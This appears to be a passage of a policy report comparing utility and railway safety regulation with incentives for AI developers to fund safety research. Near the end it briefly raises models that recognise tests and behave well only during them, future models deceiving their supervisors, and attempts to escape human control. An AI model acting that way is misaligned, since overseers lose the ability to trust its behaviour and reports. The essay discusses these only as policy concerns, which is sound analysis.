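From 2014, the commission also required utilities to base their rate cases on a risk assessment. Each company identifies its main dangers, proposes ways to reduce them and asks for the money. It must later report how the costs and benefits compared with its predictions.

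Basing safety spending on a company's own risk rankings should direct money to the most serious dangers, but only if the company ranks them correctly. In its first assessment, in November 2017, PG&E ranked wildfires eighth. It moved wildfires to first place after the disastrous fires of 2017 and 2018. An AI developer could have even more trouble ranking dangers that no model has yet caused.

The California Senate's review argued that putting safety into a rate case also favours expensive solutions. Before the San Bruno explosion, electrical work at a gas pipeline station had caused pressure to rise. PG&E could respond by replacing old pipes or by improving how its staff communicate during such work. The second option is much cheaper, so it gets less attention in a proceeding about money. Similarly, an AI developer might ask for a large new testing centre when letting its safety researchers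 delay a release would do more good.

Measures of success can also be misleading. PG&E reported that between 2018 and 2019, accidental damage to gas pipes by people digging fell from 1.72 to 1.04 incidents per 1,000 requests to mark buried pipes. But wildfire work on electricity poles had led to many more requests, which rose by 41% across Northern California. If requests in PG&E's area rose by the same percentage, the rate would have fallen to about 1.22 even with no change in the number of incidents, enough to meet the company's target of 1.23. PG&E nevertheless proposed to base 7.5% of its executives' short-term bonuses on this measure. An AI developer could similarly lower its reported rate of dangerous behaviour by running thousands of easy tests, without making its models any safer.

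### The 2024 audit

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Cost Recovery Application 23-06-008 Gas Safety and Electric Modernization Expenditures Performance Audit* (2024) examined $238 million that PG&E had recorded in 13 accounts, mostly for 2022. The auditors found about $4.5 million of overstated or unsupported costs, or 1.9% of the total. About $4 million was for first-time pipeline inspections that PG&E should not have charged to the account it used. PG&E had paid another $469,000 to a contractor whose equipment sat idle because a different contractor's tool was damaged, and about $40,000 for employees' lodging and tools.

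The auditors also found that PG&E had used the wrong completion date for some new equipment, which misstated part of an $820,000 claim. PG&E accepted all the findings except the one about idle equipment, though it asked for changes to the description of the employees' costs.

These are fairly small errors, but the audit had a different purpose from Overland's. PG&E had already spent the money and wanted customers to reimburse it, so the auditors checked whether it had claimed too much. They did not examine whether the company had left other safety money unspent or whether the inspections had made its pipelines safer.

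### Did tracking the money improve safety?

PG&E's gas system improved after San Bruno. According to company figures in the Senate's review, PG&E replaced more than 269 miles of transmission pipe from 2011 to 2019, or about 30 miles a year, compared with nine miles in 2010. It also tested the strength of more than 1,495 miles of pipe, after testing none in 2010, and installed 360 automated valves. Its average response time to reports of a gas smell fell from 33.3 to 20.8 minutes.

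Better accounting probably contributed little to these changes. Many followed direct orders and recommendations from safety investigators, and the commission more than tripled its number of gas safety inspectors. PG&E also faced large penalties, and in 2016 a jury convicted it of breaking pipeline safety law and obstructing the federal investigation. Much of the work had begun before the first spending report appeared.

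The reports did give the commission better information. They could show that PG&E had barely started a mapping project, and the commission could ask why. But careful accounting did not prevent other failures. In a later case, pressure from managers led PG&E staff to falsify records about marking buried pipes for people who planned to dig.

### Auditing research

An inspector can fairly easily check whether a company has replaced a mile of pipe by visiting the site, and an engineer can test the new pipe. Research is harder to check because a poor team may publish ten reports that make no difference, and even a good team may find nothing after a year on a question.

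A one-way balancing account could stop an AI developer from keeping unspent research money, but not from spending it badly. PG&E's cheaper inspections counted as inspections even though they could not find faulty seams. A developer could likewise run a standard set of automated tests instead of a difficult study of whether its model deceives people. If it spent the savings on more tests, its accounts would show that it had used the whole research budget.

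Regulators would therefore need to see how the developer made its decisions. The strongest evidence against PG&E came from documents showing what its engineers wanted and what its managers approved or postponed. A regulator could require an AI developer to keep similar records of its safety researchers' requests for staff and computing power, and let the researchers report refusals confidentially. Managers who knew outsiders would read these records might discourage researchers from putting requests in writing, so the regulator would also have to interview the researchers.

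Wetzell could act on PG&E's documents because California law already required safe service, regardless of the company's approved budget. Without a similar law for AI, a price regulator that discovered a developer had cut important research might only be able to return the money to customers.

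## Railways: maintenance and accidents under rate control and after it

PG&E cut pipeline inspections while earning more than its permitted profit. Many US railways in the 1960s and 1970s, by contrast, earned too little to keep their track in repair, and accidents rose. In 1980 Congress removed most federal control over freight rates. Profits then recovered, and by the mid-1990s the rate of collisions and derailments had fallen by about three-quarters. Railway companies credit deregulation and the investment it made possible, while federal safety officials also credit their inspectors.

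### Rates, closures and loss-making lines

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887, regulated almost all rail freight rates until 1976. *Railroad Regulation* (1990), a report by GAO, the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how the system worked. Railways published their rates, often after agreeing them in industry groups called rate bureaus. The ICC could suspend a rate change, even a cut, while it investigated. For most of the 1960s and 1970s it also stopped railways from negotiating individual contracts with customers. Reviews took time, so rates lagged behind costs when inflation was high, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Impact of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980*.

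A railway also needed the ICC's permission to close a line, which could take several years to get. In the meantime, profits from busy freight routes had to subsidize branch lines with little traffic. Freight profits also had to cover losses on many long-distance passenger trains until Amtrak took over most of those trains in 1971.

Suppose a railway has $1 billion invested and needs to earn 7%, or $70 million a year. Its main lines earn $100 million, but branches it cannot close lose $60 million, which leaves $40 million. If it postpones $30 million of track repairs, it can report $70 million. Well-maintained track takes years to wear out, so customers may not notice for some time.

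The ICC was only partly to blame for the railways' poor finances. GAO also lists publicly funded highways and waterways, people and factories moving away from the old rail network, and inefficient work rules. Railways carried about three-quarters of freight between US cities in 1929 but 38% in 1980. The constitutional right to a fair return was little help to a railway whose customers could switch to trucks or barges.

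### Postponed repairs and rising accidents

During the 1970s the largest railways earned an average of about 2.5% a year on their investment. Their return to shareholders averaged less than 3% in the late 1970s, when utilities earned about 12%, so railways could not easily attract new capital. By June 1976 they had postponed more than $4 billion of maintenance and investment. Federal officials estimated that the shortfall could reach $13 billion to $16 billion by 1985 if nothing changed.

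Several large railways in the north-east went bankrupt in the early 1970s, and the government combined them into a new company, Conrail. The Federal Railroad Administration counts nine bankrupt railways before the 1980 reform. Brookings' *The Success of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980* reports that many observers thought the government might have to nationalise the industry.

Safety stopped improving after decades of progress. Savage (1998), in *The Economics of Railroad Safety*, reports that railway workers' fatal accident rate rose 16% and their injury rate 75% between 1960 and 1970. Track defects caused twice as many accidents per ton-mile (one ton of freight moved one mile) in 1974 as in 1966. Railways had also introduced larger freight cars, which broke more rails, so postponed repairs were not the only cause.

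Shareholders of a nearly bankrupt company have a particular reason to take such risks. Suppose that postponing repairs saves $10 million but creates a 10% chance of an accident that costs $200 million. A healthy railway would lose $20 million on average from accidents, so it should do the repairs. But if a struggling railway is worth only $30 million to its shareholders, that is the most they can lose, and their average loss is $3 million. They therefore gain $7 million on average by postponing the repairs. A future buyer should pay less for run-down track, which ought to discourage this, but Savage thinks it did not restrain several railways in the 1960s.

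In a 1983 study, which Savage summarises, the economist Devra Golbe compared the net income of 90 of the larger railways from 1963 to 1967 with their collisions and derailments, both measured per ton-mile. Railways that lost money had accident rates two-thirds higher than profitable ones. Among the railways losing money, those with larger losses tended to have more accidents.

This fits the idea that poor railways neglected safety but does not prove it. A railway with short routes and busy yards might have both low profits and many accidents even if it maintained its track well. Accidents also cost money, so they could have caused some of the losses. The ICC regulated all 90 railways, so the study cannot show what would have happened without rate control.

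### What changed in 1980

Congress began to loosen the rules in 1976 and went much further with the Staggers Rail Act of October 1980. After that, the ICC could limit a rate only where the railway faced no effective competition and the rate was well above the direct cost of the service. The current threshold is 180% of that cost. Railways could sign confidential contracts with customers and cancel shared routes that lost money. The ICC had to decide on any line closure within 255 days.

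GAO and Savage give these figures for the industry before and after the Act:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average return on investment, large railways | about 2.5% in the 1970s | 4.9% in the 1980s |
| Yearly capital spending on track and structures | less than $1 billion in 1980 | more than $3 billion in 1985 |
| Collisions and derailments per train mile, late 1970s = 100 | 100 | about 25 in 1996 |
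| Track-caused accidents per mile of track, 1978 = 100 | 100 | about 25 by the mid-1990s |

Part of the reported increase in capital spending came from a change in accounting. After the ICC revised its rules in 1983, railways began to record most replacement of rails and ties as investment instead of as a running cost. Reported capital spending would have risen even if they had laid no more track. A regulator that let an AI developer capitalise its research could produce a similar jump in reported safety investment.

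With more freedom to set rates, the railways recovered by winning traffic with lower prices and cutting their costs even faster than their revenue fell. Average freight rates fell about 22% after inflation between 1980 and 1987. The largest railways almost halved their workforce between 1980 and 1988, from about 458,000 to 236,000, and closed or sold many unprofitable lines. Even then, most earned less than their cost of capital.

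The old system therefore seems to have done more harm by controlling which services railways had to run, and on what terms, than by keeping average prices low. A regulator could strain an AI developer's budget in the same way by requiring it to keep old models available at fixed prices, even if its average price seemed high enough to pay for safety research.

### Did freer pricing make railways safer?

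Accidents began to fall before the Act could have had much effect. Track-caused accidents per mile of track rose by two-thirds between 1975 and 1978, then started to decline. The Act became law in late 1980, and track investment did not increase much until 1982. The 1976 reform and public money may have helped. The National Academies note that the government had rescued some railways with subsidies before the Act.

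Federal track standards are another possible cause of the fall in accidents. A 1970 law gave the Federal Railroad Administration power over all areas of railway safety, and the agency then sorted track into six categories, each with its own speed limit and engineering requirements. Accidents kept rising for several years after it wrote these rules. But the agency hired most of its inspectors later, and inspections began to increase sharply in 1978, just as the accident rate peaked.

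This timing supports the agency's claim that enforcement helped, although the inspections had weaknesses. Inspectors looked for individual defects, such as missing spikes, and rarely assessed a railway's whole maintenance programme. Fines were small and could take two years to arrive. Railway managers complained that their crews had to follow inspectors around fixing minor faults instead of doing planned repairs. Inspections and investment rose together from the early 1980s, so their effects are very hard to separate. The agency accepts that nobody can prove how much each contributed.

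Closing bad lines can explain only a small part of the improvement. From 1981 to early 1989, Conrail received permission to abandon about 12% of its track, and other railways applied to abandon about 6% of theirs. If a tenth of all track had closed, those lines would have had to cause more than three-quarters of track accidents to account for the whole fall, which is implausible for lines with so few trains.

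A decline in switching, which means sorting freight cars and assembling them into trains, was probably more important. Switching fell from about 30% of train miles in the mid-1970s to 13% in the mid-1990s. Yards and sidings still accounted for about 60% of derailments in the mid-1990s, so a derailment was roughly ten times as likely per mile of switching as per mile of ordinary running. If the same ratio applied in the 1970s, the decline in switching alone would have cut the derailment rate by about 40%.

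The Staggers Act encouraged this change by making it easier for railways to merge and to carry freight the whole way on their own tracks. Some of the safety improvement therefore came from freer operation rather than from larger maintenance budgets. According to GAO, defective track caused about 39% of train accidents in 1982 and still caused nearly a third in 1988. If better track had been the main reason for the improvement, defective track's share of accidents should have fallen much further.

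Two later studies tried to separate these causes statistically. In *Changes in Railroad Track Accident Rates* (2002), the economist Scott Dennis compared the effects of investment, safety rules and other factors from 1983 to 1994. Track accidents were less frequent when investment was higher, but had no clear relationship with federal inspections or with how well railways followed the track standards. However, fear of inspectors may have led railways to invest. Dennis also had no data from before the Act, and in 1998 he was a senior economist at the railways' trade association.

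The second study makes a much stronger claim for the Staggers Act. *Mandated Reciprocal Switching May Cause More Railroad Worker Accidents and Casualties* (McLaughlin, 2022) opposes a proposed rule on switching and attaches a 2016 study that McLaughlin wrote with Jerry Ellig. They measured economic and safety regulation by counting words such as "must" and "shall" in federal rules, then compared both with accidents at eight large freight railways from 1978 to 2013. Accidents fell from 2,292 to 358 per hundred million train miles in that period, and the study attributes about 89% of the fall to the Act.

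That estimate is far more precise than the evidence justifies. Only 24 of the study's 274 observations come from before the Act took effect, and it has no comparison group of railways that remained under the old rules. Its main variable marks every year from 1981 onwards, so it may also capture other lasting changes from around that time. The study treats new technology mainly as a steady trend, which could miss sudden improvements. When Ellig and McLaughlin looked only at the three years on either side of the Act, their estimate of its lasting effect was not statistically significant.

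Using figures for only the eight large railways may also make the result look better than it is. Large companies sold many poor branch lines to small companies, and later accidents on those lines would not appear in the figures. In the mid-1990s the smallest railways had almost four times as many derailments per train mile as the largest.

Ellig and McLaughlin's finding on safety rules is more useful, though it has the same weaknesses. Before the Act, more safety regulation was associated with fewer accidents, but afterwards there was no clear relationship. They think safety rules did the most good when economic regulation had weakened railways' own reasons to operate safely. If that is right, a government that imposed tight price control on AI developers would have a greater need for separate safety rules.

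### Trucks, airlines and injured workers

For comparison, Congress also deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, and many people feared that competition would lead companies to cut corners on safety. In a 1989 conference book edited by Leon Moses and Ian Savage, one study found that new trucking companies had worse safety records than average, and another found that new airlines were about as safe as established ones. The book did not cover railways, and it appeared only a decade after deregulation, too early to judge long-term effects.

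Savage (2004), in *Trends in Transportation Employee Injuries Since Economic Deregulation*, later compared worker injuries in railways, trucking and aviation from 1973 to 2001 and tested whether the trends changed after deregulation. To remove the effects of booms and recessions, he took the rate of injuries that made workers miss work or restricted their duties and divided it by the same rate in manufacturing. Railway injuries rose relative to manufacturing until 1980 and fell afterwards. He found no significant change in trucking or aviation.

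Freer pricing does not seem to improve safety in every industry. Railways may have gained more because they had so much neglected track and equipment to repair. But at least 85% of railway workers' injuries do not involve a moving train, so injuries are a poor measure of track condition. The Federal Railroad Administration, which collects the railway data, also broadened its definition of an injury in 1975. This could explain some of the earlier rise, although Savage considers the figures he used consistent over time.

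### When railways had the money

Better finances did not always lead to better safety. In the mid-1990s the Union Pacific railway grew by 80% when it bought two other companies. It was solvent, but to recover the cost and show shareholders that the purchases had raised profits, it cut the number of supervisors and of the dispatchers who control train movements. Delays and accidents soon increased, and customers and the government demanded changes.

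Britain's Railtrack is a more serious example. The government sold the company in 1996 as part of privatising the railways. Railtrack owned the track and signals, charged train companies to use them, and paid contractors to maintain them. A regulator set Railtrack's charges for several years at a time.

On 17 October 2000 an express train derailed near Hatfield, north of London, when a badly cracked rail broke into hundreds of pieces. Four people died and more than 70 were injured. Railtrack and its contractor, Balfour Beatty, knew about the cracks. A replacement rail had lain beside the track for months, but nobody had installed it or imposed a speed limit.

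The official investigation blamed Balfour Beatty for failing to inspect and maintain the rail properly, and Railtrack for failing to supervise the contractor and organise the rail's replacement. In 2005 a court fined Balfour Beatty £10 million, later reduced to £7.5 million, and fined Railtrack's successor £3.5 million.

Railtrack also lacked good records of its track's condition, so it could not quickly tell where else a rail might break. It imposed more than a thousand emergency speed limits, which disrupted train services for months. The cost of repairs and compensation helped push it into insolvency in October 2001. Network Rail, a company without shareholders, took over in 2002.

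The price control probably contributed to these failures, but they were still avoidable. Railtrack could keep what it saved on maintenance until the next price review. Most of what it charged train companies was fixed, so it earned little from extra trains, even though they wore out the track faster. It also had to compensate train companies for delays, which made it expensive to close a line for repairs. But Railtrack made profits and paid dividends in the years before the accident, and the new rail had already been bought. The regulator had also warned the company in 1999 about the growing number of broken rails.

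One accident does not show that privatisation made British railways more dangerous overall. Ellig and McLaughlin cite several studies, including a 2007 study of British rail privatisation, that found economic deregulation either improved safety or had no clear effect on it.

### Maintenance and safety research

Like track maintenance, safety research is easy to postpone when money is short. Union Pacific's cuts suggest that a higher price limit would not by itself ensure that an AI developer did the research. Before the Hatfield crash, Railtrack's engineers had found the problem, but the company failed to act on it. An AI developer could likewise fund excellent research on its models' dangers and still be slow to fix them.

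The pressure to cut safety research could be stronger than the pressure to cut maintenance, because an AI developer might bear much less of the damage from a dangerous model than a railway bears from its own accidents. Savage estimates that damage to railway property made up 42% of the cost of US collisions and derailments in 1996, and harm to bystanders only about 8%. Railways neglected their track in the 1960s and 1970s even though they bore much of the cost of accidents.

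Engineers can also estimate how many rails and ties wear out each year, so in 1976 federal officials could estimate how much maintenance railways had postponed. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for safety research, so a developer could fall far behind on it without the backlog showing in its accounts.

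## Nuclear plants and price-capped networks: safety and quality under stronger profit incentives

Congress deregulated all US railways at once, which makes it hard to tell how much freer pricing contributed to their recovery. Nuclear power offers a better comparison because only about half of US reactors moved from cost-of-service rates to competitive electricity markets around 2000. Owners of those reactors kept whatever they saved, while the other half stayed under price regulation. Price-capped electricity and telephone networks provide further evidence, because a cap also lets a company keep its savings for several years.

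### Early worries about nuclear incentives

A regulated utility could usually charge customers for the cost of running a reactor. An owner in a competitive market had to cover that cost by selling electricity at the market price, so many people feared that new owners would cut spending on safety. GAO's *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach* cites a 1998 study that found as many as 26 nuclear sites vulnerable to closure because their production costs exceeded the expected price of electricity.

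The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the safety of US reactors but not their prices, had already faced a smaller version of this problem. By 1990 a number of state price regulators were rewarding or penalising utilities for their reactors' performance, often measured by capacity factor, a reactor's actual output as a share of the most it could produce. In a 1991 policy statement, *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives*, the NRC said it believed these schemes had little influence on safety at the time, but worried that a utility trying to meet a target might rush its work, cut corners or keep running a reactor that needed maintenance.

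The NRC particularly disliked sharp thresholds and short measurement periods. Suppose a reactor is on course to finish the year at 70.1% of capacity, and its owner will lose $20 million if the figure falls below 70%. If engineers stop the reactor for two days in the last week to examine a valve, the figure will fall to about 69.6% and the owner will lose the full $20 million. If the penalty were instead $2 million for each percentage point, the stop would cost about $1.1 million. The NRC suggested setting no reward or penalty across a fairly broad range of acceptable performance, and averaging performance over three or four years. A two-day stop lowers a four-year average by only 0.14 points.

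Some states already had schemes of this kind. New York used a sliding scale, and North Carolina did not automatically penalise a utility for missing its target if the utility could show it had run its reactors prudently. In California, PG&E had agreed in 1988 to bear the risk of equipment failures and long outages at its Diablo Canyon plant for 28 years. A company bound for that long has far more reason to maintain its equipment than one whose prices a regulator will reset in three years.

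The NRC also objected when states tied money to its inspection scores. The scores did not cover every important part of a plant's performance, and the NRC wanted utilities to concentrate on the problems its inspectors described. With money at stake, a utility might look for quick ways to raise its score instead.

### Reactors that changed hands

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, examined what happened after utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. The median transfer took place in 2001. She compared these reactors with those that stayed under price regulation, using a method called difference-in-differences:

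estimated effect = (change at transferred reactors) − (change at other reactors)

For example, suppose unsafe events fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at transferred reactors and from 0.9 to 0.6 at other reactors. The estimated effect of the transfer would be a reduction of 0.1 events a year, because events fell by 0.3 at the other reactors without a transfer. This comparison removes the effect of nationwide trends, such as better equipment or stricter inspections, as long as they would have affected both groups equally. Hausman also adjusted for differences in the plants' technology and size.

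She measured safety by the number of "initiating events" (unplanned changes in a reactor's power that indicate a malfunction), fires, serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator, and workers' radiation exposure. All four fell at the transferred reactors relative to the others. The estimates were noisy because unsafe events are rare, but the results held up under several specifications.

Safety changes are hard to measure when events are rare. If 50 reactors average one event each per year, chance alone will typically move the yearly total up or down by about seven. A real improvement of 10%, or five events, could easily go unnoticed in a single year. Several years of data help, but the comparison group's total also fluctuates.

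Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the result for initiating events. After correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods, they found a much smaller and less significant effect. When they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only data from before 2008, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019).

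If new owners improved their maintenance soon after 2001, the effect probably should not depend so heavily on two years near the end of the decade, so the case that the transfers made reactors safer is fairly weak. But neither analysis found that safety got significantly worse, as critics of the sales had feared it would.

The reactors also ran more. Hausman cites a study by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, which found that the transfers raised generation by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year in total. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (Karney, 2019) confirmed the increase with additional years of data. The extra running time makes the safety record look somewhat better. If a reactor goes from running 80% of the time to 90% and has the same number of accidents, its accidents per hour of operation fall by 11%.

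### The cost of an unplanned shutdown

Hausman's explanation is that a safety problem can be very expensive for an owner that sells electricity at market prices. A reactor costs a lot to build but little to run, so it usually earns a large margin on each unit of power. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity for $30 per megawatt-hour more than it costs to produce, a shutdown costs the owner $720,000 a day, or $21.6 million over 30 days. A $2 million repair that reduces the chance of a 30-day shutdown from 15% to 5% saves $2.16 million on average, so the owner should pay for it. A regulated utility that could charge customers for replacement power would have had less reason to make the repair.

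Better management may also matter apart from the profit motive. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, cites a study of Indian states that transferred their coal plants to separate state-owned companies. Unplanned outages at those plants fell by 25%. Private shareholders cannot explain that improvement, although coal plants in India are a fairly distant comparison.

The cost of lost output can also work against safety. An owner that loses $720,000 a day has a strong reason to prevent a breakdown, but also to avoid stopping a working reactor for a precautionary inspection. Suppose a five-day inspection would cost $3.6 million and remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would destroy a $1 billion plant and cause $10 billion of damage to other people. The owner's expected loss from the accident is $1 million, so it would save money by skipping the inspection. The expected damage to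 other people is $10 million, so the public would be much better off with the inspection.

US law makes this gap larger. The economist Heyes writes that the Price-Anderson Act has largely removed individual operators' liability for damage outside their plants. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell (1987) put the cover then required by the Act at about $660 million, a small part of what a very serious accident could cost.

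Hausman therefore thinks that strict safety regulation remains essential. She argues that safety improved partly because the NRC could shut down a plant it considered unsafe, so owners risked losing income if they endangered the public. She also warns that the result may not apply to a plant about to close, since its owner has few future profits to protect. Struggling railways postponed repairs for a similar reason.

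Nuclear companies also inspect one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a non-profit organisation whose inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants. They had a strong common interest in safety because a serious accident at one reactor could turn the public against all of them. Wolak and Taylor give the institute part of the credit for the industry's relative success in managing risk, and say it provides comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives. They also think changes in the electricity industry's structure have created new conflicts between public safety and companies' finances, which may require changes to safety regulation.

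AI developers also share an interest in avoiding a disaster, and their engineers would understand one another's systems better than most government inspectors would. But AI developers compete directly, whereas most nuclear utilities still had separate territories when they set up their inspection system. An inspector from a rival AI company might learn valuable secrets.

The nuclear evidence would apply best to AI if a regulator could take a dangerous model off the market. Developers would then have a financial reason to fund safety research, because they would lose sales if a model proved dangerous, as they would under a binding commitment to pause. If the regulator lacked that power, a developer would lose sales mainly from failures that bothered its own customers.

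### Power cuts and price caps

A local electricity network has no rivals, so customers who suffer more power cuts cannot switch. Joskow (2008), in *Incentive Regulation and Its Application to Electricity Networks*, explains that any scheme that rewards only lower costs can also encourage lower quality, if quality costs money. The incentive to cut quality grows with the share of savings the company keeps.

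Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka (2010) found that incentive regulation, which includes price caps and similar schemes, was associated with longer power cuts in the United States from 1993 to 1999, except where the scheme included explicit financial penalties for poor service. Brown and Sappington (2023) summarise their study in *Designing Incentive Regulation in the Electricity Sector*.

Cost-cutting is likely to show up in longer power cuts, because a company can save money immediately by employing fewer repair crews. But equipment may take years to deteriorate, so seven years of data might miss much of the damage from cutting maintenance.

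A penalty can remove the temptation to cut service quality if it matches what customers lose. Suppose a company can save $2 million a year by dismissing a repair crew, but customers would then suffer longer power cuts that cost them $3 million. The company would dismiss the crew if there were no penalty, but would keep it if the regulator charged $3 million for the extra delay. The regulator needs to measure the delay and estimate how much it harms customers, but does not need to know what the crew costs.

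Many penalties are much smaller than this. In Hawaii, a utility pays nothing if its reliability is within one standard deviation of its historical level, and the maximum penalty is 0.2 percentage points of return, or $10 million for a company with $5 billion of shareholder equity. British distribution companies have faced penalties or rewards of up to 2.5 points, or $125 million for a company of the same size. If such a company could save $30 million a year by neglecting its network, it would still profit after the maximum penalty in Hawaii, but not in Britain.

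Service on British networks improved under price caps. Joskow reports that customers had fewer interruptions and lost fewer minutes of service after privatisation in 1990, and thinks this was probably because the regulator included quality standards. Privatisation and other reforms happened at the same time, so the effect of the price caps is hard to isolate. A later study that Brown and Sappington cite also found better service in Britain when companies had explicit financial incentives to provide it. The same companies did little research until customers began paying for it in 2005.

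Results elsewhere have been less encouraging. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Ontario's Failed Experiment (Part 1)* (2009) reports that reliability in Ontario declined after ten years of incentive regulation. Brown and Sappington describe the evidence on electricity quality as mixed, while the productivity studies they review generally find improvements. One would expect this if price caps always reward lower costs but only sometimes penalise poor service.

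### Telephone companies

US telephone companies provide a longer record because many states replaced rate-of-return regulation with price caps in the late 1980s and 1990s. *The Impact of State Incentive Regulation on the U.S. Telecommunications Industry* (Ai and Sappington, 2002) compared the systems from 1986 to 1999. Companies modernised their networks more under price caps than under rate-of-return regulation, but their total investment did not differ systematically. Price caps also reduced costs where local competition was strong enough. Residential rates and company profits did not differ consistently.

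These findings are evidence against the idea that price caps make companies neglect all long-term spending. Modern equipment can be cheaper to run and support new services, so a telephone company that keeps what it saves may have good reason to buy it. Companies don't have this incentive to fund research that brings in no money.

Service quality is harder to summarise because it has many parts. Ai, Martinez and Sappington's *Technical Appendix to Accompany “Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality”* tracks measures from 1991 to 2002 such as the share of promised installations completed on time, with separate figures for households and businesses. A company might complete more installations on time while taking longer to repair faults. Abel's (2000) review of price-cap studies, *The State Telecommunications Industry Under Price-Cap Regulation*, lists aggregation and the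 timing of measurement among the pitfalls for researchers. An average of several measures could hide a serious decline in one of them, and a study that ended too early could miss the effects of poor maintenance.

Telephone regulators had plenty to measure because companies handled huge numbers of installations and repairs, and customers complained when something went wrong. An AI regulator could similarly track how often a service was down or how quickly a developer fixed reported faults, but it would learn little from good results about the developer's research on the dangers of future models.

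### Alignment research and unmeasured quality

Reactor owners lost income when their plants stopped, and British networks paid for poor reliability, so both had financial reasons to prevent these problems. Power cuts lasted longer where US electricity companies faced no explicit penalty. Stronger profit incentives seem to protect the aspects of quality that affect a company's income, and to put pressure on those that nobody measures or pays for.

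AI safety work includes both kinds. A developer's incentives depend largely on who would notice a failure:

| Possible failure | Who would notice | Developer's incentive to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives a bank unreliable answers | The bank | Strong, because the bank may leave |
| A model leaks a customer's data | The customer, and perhaps a court | Fairly strong |
| A model helps a stranger plan an attack | The victims, or an outside tester | Weak without penalties or required tests |
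| A future model deceives the people supervising it | Possibly nobody until it causes harm | Weakest |

Alignment research that makes today's models follow instructions better belongs near the top of the table, and a developer would probably protect it under a price cap. Research on deception by future models belongs at the bottom. Cutting it would be an easy way to save money, because customers would notice no difference in the product and most of the harm might fall on other people.

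A regulator could try to make such research a higher priority by measuring deception and penalising it. This would help if the tests were good, but a developer could train its models to pass those particular tests, much as the NRC feared that utilities would focus on inspection scores. A model that could recognise a test might also behave well only during tests.

Rare disasters are even harder to deal with. Suppose an inspection team costs a network company $2 million a year and prevents a failure that would otherwise happen about once every 50 years and cost the public $200 million. The team saves the public an average of $4 million a year. If the company dismisses the team at the start of a five-year price cap, it saves $10 million, and there is a 90% chance that no failure will occur before the next price review. The regulator would probably see lower costs and an unchanged safety record.

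The most serious limit on Hausman's findings is that they don't directly measure the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. She acknowledges that nobody can measure it directly, and presumes that it rises and falls with the events she counted. There is good reason to think so, because the NRC notes that an unplanned shutdown puts stress on a reactor's safety systems and could, with low probability, start a more serious accident. But unplanned shutdowns are also the events that cost owners the most money, so a fall in shutdowns could mean either that maintenance improved or that managers were slower to stop a reactor when something looked wrong. Fires and radiation exposure also fell, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

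AI researchers know much less than nuclear engineers about how small failures relate to catastrophic ones. Engineers can trace the steps from a broken pump to a damaged reactor core, but nobody can yet trace the steps from a chatbot's harmless lie to a serious attempt to escape human control. A fall in minor AI incidents would therefore be weak evidence that the larger danger had shrunk.

Threatening a company with the full cost of a disaster would not solve the problem either, because, as Brown and Sappington point out, such penalties are usually impossible to collect from a company they would bankrupt. PG&E filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2019, when it faced billions of dollars in potential wildfire liabilities. Regulators therefore often order specific precautions, such as burying cables or reinforcing poles, and let the company recover the cost from customers.

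A regulator could treat alignment research the same way, requiring a developer to do it and letting the developer recover the cost through its prices. But the regulator would have to order the work without knowing how much safer it would make the models.

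## A worked example: one AI developer's safety budget under five rules

An invented company can show how much a developer would gain by cutting safety research, and how far different rules would change that. All of its figures are illustrative. It earns $60 billion a year from customers, owns $100 billion of computing assets and spends $2 billion a year on safety research. Its regulator, where it has one, permits a 10% return on the assets. Ignoring taxes, the $60 billion covers:

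$2 billion safety research + $28 billion other operating costs + $20 billion depreciation + $10 billion return

The company spends $20 billion a year on new computers to offset depreciation, so its assets stay at $100 billion.

Suppose its managers cut safety research by $500 million a year, a quarter of the budget, for four years, while sales and other costs stay the same. The cut frees $2 billion in total, and the rules determine who gets it.

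### Who keeps the $2 billion

Without price control, shareholders keep the whole saving. Under cost-of-service rates, they keep it until the regulator resets rates after two years and lowers prices by $500 million a year. Under a four-year price cap, they keep it for all four years, while a one-way balancing account returns it to customers.

Under a levy, the developer collects $2 billion a year from customers, about 3.3% of its revenue, and passes it to an outside research body. The developer does not control this money, so it cannot cut the research, but the outside researchers would still need access to its models.

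| Rule | Developer keeps | Customers keep | Research body spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No price control | 4 × $500 million = $2.0 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Cost-of-service rates, reset after two years | 2 × $500 million = $1.0 billion | 2 × $500 million = $1.0 billion | $0 |
| Four-year price cap | 4 × $500 million = $2.0 billion | $0 | $0 |
| One-way balancing account | $0 | 4 × $500 million = $2.0 billion | $0 |
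| Levy for outside research | $0 | $0 | 4 × $500 million = $2.0 billion |

Over four years, a developer gains as much from the cut under the price cap as it would without regulation. The difference comes later, because an unregulated developer may keep the saving for good. Shareholders who discount future profits by 10% a year would value a permanent saving of $500 million a year at $5 billion, four years of it at about $1.6 billion, and two years at about $0.9 billion. Even a price cap therefore removes about two-thirds of the long-run reward for cutting.

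None of these rules deals with the cost of delay. Suppose a new model would raise sales by 20%, or $1 billion a month, and safety research might show that the developer should postpone its release. A one-month delay would cost as much revenue as the cut saves in two years. A developer that feared such a finding might cut the research even if it had to return all the savings to customers.

### Reset dates and the risk of refusal

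The developer may also worry that the regulator will disallow the cost of research it continues to do. Let T be the number of years before the reset, and p the chance that the regulator then refuses to let the developer recover the $500 million a year. If the developer would otherwise go on paying for the research itself, its expected gain from cutting over the four years is:

$500 million × [T + p × (4 − T)]

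The first term is the saving it keeps before the reset, and the second is the expected loss it avoids afterwards.

| Years before the reset | No risk of refusal | 25% risk | 50% risk | Certain refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
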